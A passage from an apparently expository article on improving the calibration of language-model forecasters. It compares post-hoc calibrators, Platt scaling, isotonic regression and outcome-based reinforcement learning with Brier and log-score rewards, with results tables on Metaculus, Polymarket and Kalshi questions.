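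On the 1,614 later test questions, the calibrator reduced Claude Sonnet 4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.104 to 0.027, close to the roughly 0.02 that chance would produce. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's ECE from 0.119 to 0.045. Isotonic regression did about as well, reaching 0.038 and 0.043 respectively, so most of this improvement didn't require a language model. Adding human forecasts to the training data slightly improved the Brier score for all four models in the main comparison but raised ECE for two of them.

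The calibrator's advantage appears on Kalshi, a platform it wasn't trained on, where the team applied the same corrections to 3,208 questions. The next table also includes two models that other teams trained on outcomes, OpenForecaster-8B (made from Qwen3-8B) and Future-as-a-label-32B (made from Qwen3-32B). "Original platforms" means Metaculus and Polymarket.

| Forecaster | ECE, original platforms | ECE, Kalshi | Brier, original platforms | Brier, Kalshi |
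|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.185 | 0.258 |
| with Platt scaling | 0.094 | 0.146 | 0.151 | 0.258 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.054 | 0.152 | 0.141 | 0.258 |
| with the calibrator | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.137 | 0.235 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| with Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
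| with the calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.133 | 0.228 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.046 | 0.159 | 0.137 | 0.258 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both made calibration worse on Kalshi. The base rate is a likely reason. Only 17% of the test events on the original platforms happened, so a correction fitted to similar questions would lower most forecasts. If events happened more often on Kalshi, as they did in KalshiBench, the corrected forecasts would be too low. The comparison also puts Platt scaling at a slight disadvantage, because the team's version multiplies the raw probability instead of its log-odds, so no choice of constants leaves good forecasts unchanged.

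The calibrator improved discrimination as well as calibration, though less on Kalshi than on the original platforms. Discrimination here is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.633 to 0.673 on the original platforms, but only from 0.609 to 0.620 on Kalshi. Some of this improvement must come from the calibrator's own forecasting, because it discriminated almost as well as Llama-3.3-70B (0.650 against 0.655) when given only the question, without the initial forecast. It had presumably learned which kinds of question usually resolve Yes.

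Yuan's team used a larger calibrator and gave it more information. The calibrator, an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, read GPT-5.1's forecasts on a question and several related ones, together with the reasoning behind each. Its training rewarded good Brier scores and penalized forecasts that contradicted each other. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and contradictions fell by more than 80%. Without the written reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain required more than adjusting the probabilities. The team doesn't report calibration error, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from better discrimination rather than better calibration.

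The gain in accuracy did not come from making the forecasts consistent. A version without the penalty for contradictions had an equally good Brier score, as did one that used ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions. The full method's advantage over a plain average of ten runs could also be due to chance ($p=0.21$).

### Why the reward matters

The most demanding remedy is to train the model itself. Developers of reasoning models often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $r$ of being right, the expected reward is $r$, whatever confidence the model states. A correct guess stated with 100% confidence therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer stated with a well-calibrated 60%.

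Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. For stated confidence $q$, the expected reward becomes

$$r-\left[r(1-q)^2+(1-r)q^2\right]=r^2-(q-r)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q=r$ and negative otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating an honest probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. The average reward for an honest forecast, $r^2$, also rises with $r$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

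When the model chooses its own answer, the reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Combining the correctness term with a log score has a similar flaw. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19, on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. A yes-or-no forecasting question fixes the event, so the model can't choose an answer it knows is wrong, and a Brier or log score is enough.

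Damani's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. With the correctness reward, the model was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed complete certainty every time. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 62% and ECE was 0.03. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty after answering and before stating its confidence lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

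Confidence also began to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the gain was more than a rescaling. A right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) under the correctness reward. On six other sets of questions, this discrimination persisted but calibration worsened. Expected calibration error was 0.21, which is poor but better than the 0.46 under the correctness reward. None of these questions were about future events.

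### Training on real outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the Brier score as the reward for forecasts of real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 more that a program had generated, and they included news headlines in the prompt. They showed the model each question only once, in date order, because on repeated passes it had started to memorize the outcomes.

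Even with a proper score as the reward, the training method can cause overconfidence. The team first used GRPO, a common method in which the model makes several forecasts for each question and learns from how each scores relative to the others. Standard GRPO divides these differences by their standard deviation, which removes information about their size. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores better by 0.01 on average. But with only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation makes every difference the same size. The 100% forecast then gains that amount nine times out of ten and loses it only once, so training pushes the model toward certainty.

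After training with standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the figure was 8%. However, the model then sometimes drifted into Chinese or wrote gibberish, so the team had to add penalties for that.

They tested the results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
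|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.089 | 0.215 |
| Trained, GRPO without the division | 0.054 | 0.192 |
| Trained, another method (ReMax), seven forecasts combined | 0.062 | 0.190 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.093 | 0.202 |
| Market price | 0.043 | 0.151 |

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of around 0.03 here by chance, so training removed a good part of the excess. But most of the improvement in the Brier score probably came from better discrimination. If the gaps were about equal across the bins, the GRPO version's calibration error in Murphy's sense fell from 0.008 to 0.003, while its Brier score fell by 0.023. In simulated one-share bets against the market, the ReMax version made a $52 profit on $433 of stakes, nearly all of it on questions priced between 40% and 60%. The profit also suggests that this version had learned more than caution, although real trades might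 not have gone through at the quoted prices.

The test questions all came after the training questions, and Turtel and colleagues screened them for leaks. But the test questions came from the same platform as the original training questions, so the study didn't test new kinds of question.

OpenForecaster-8B is a better test of that. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) presents the OpenForesight dataset used to train it. Language models generated 745,000 short-answer questions from about 248,000 news articles, and filtering left about 52,000. Many draft questions contained clues to their own answers, and training without removing these clues made the model worse at forecasting.

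The reward combines accuracy with a Brier-type score equivalent to the one Damani's team used. In the team's tests, accuracy alone hurt calibration, and the Brier-type score alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. The formula above may explain the lack of exploration. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, stating that confidence honestly earns an average reward of 0.05², or 0.0025, so finding a guess with a 10% chance adds less than 0.01. An extra point for a correct answer makes the search worthwhile without changing which confidence is best to state.

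In Dai and colleagues' comparison, OpenForecaster-8B was better calibrated than Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, on both the original platforms and Kalshi. Its discrimination also improved, from 0.633 to 0.663 on the original platforms and from 0.609 to 0.632 on Kalshi. Both sets of questions were later than its training data, and their yes-or-no format differed from most of its training questions, so this is the best evidence that the benefits of outcome training can transfer. But applying isotonic regression to Qwen3-8B's forecasts gave a lower ECE on the original platforms, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

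Training that improves calibration on one set of questions can worsen it on another. Future-as-a-label-32B was trained on 5,120 questions from news articles, with the log score as its reward. Its ECE fell from 0.111 to 0.046 on Metaculus and Polymarket questions but rose from 0.097 to 0.159 on Kalshi questions, where its Brier score also got worse. The Kalshi questions may have had a different base rate or mix of topics from the training data.

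Outcome training doesn't always fully correct calibration, even on familiar questions. Sarfati and colleagues found that Eternis-Forecaster 8B was still overconfident after it, and the small Qwen model that Afifi and colleagues trained was still poorly calibrated when it wasn't given the market price.

### Learning from questions that are still open

All of these tests of outcome training used questions that had already resolved. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that training on questions made from news has not yet been proven in real-money trading or in tournaments against experts. It also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalize. If an unlikely event happens, training reinforces an attempt that gave it a 90% chance, along with that attempt's reasoning, even if the reasoning was bad.

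Most of these models also learned from articles collected for them, so training didn't improve their ability to do research. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training system intended to fix this. The model searches the web itself, forecasts questions that are still open, and receives its reward when they resolve. As in a live test, this prevents the answers from leaking, but training has to wait for the outcomes.
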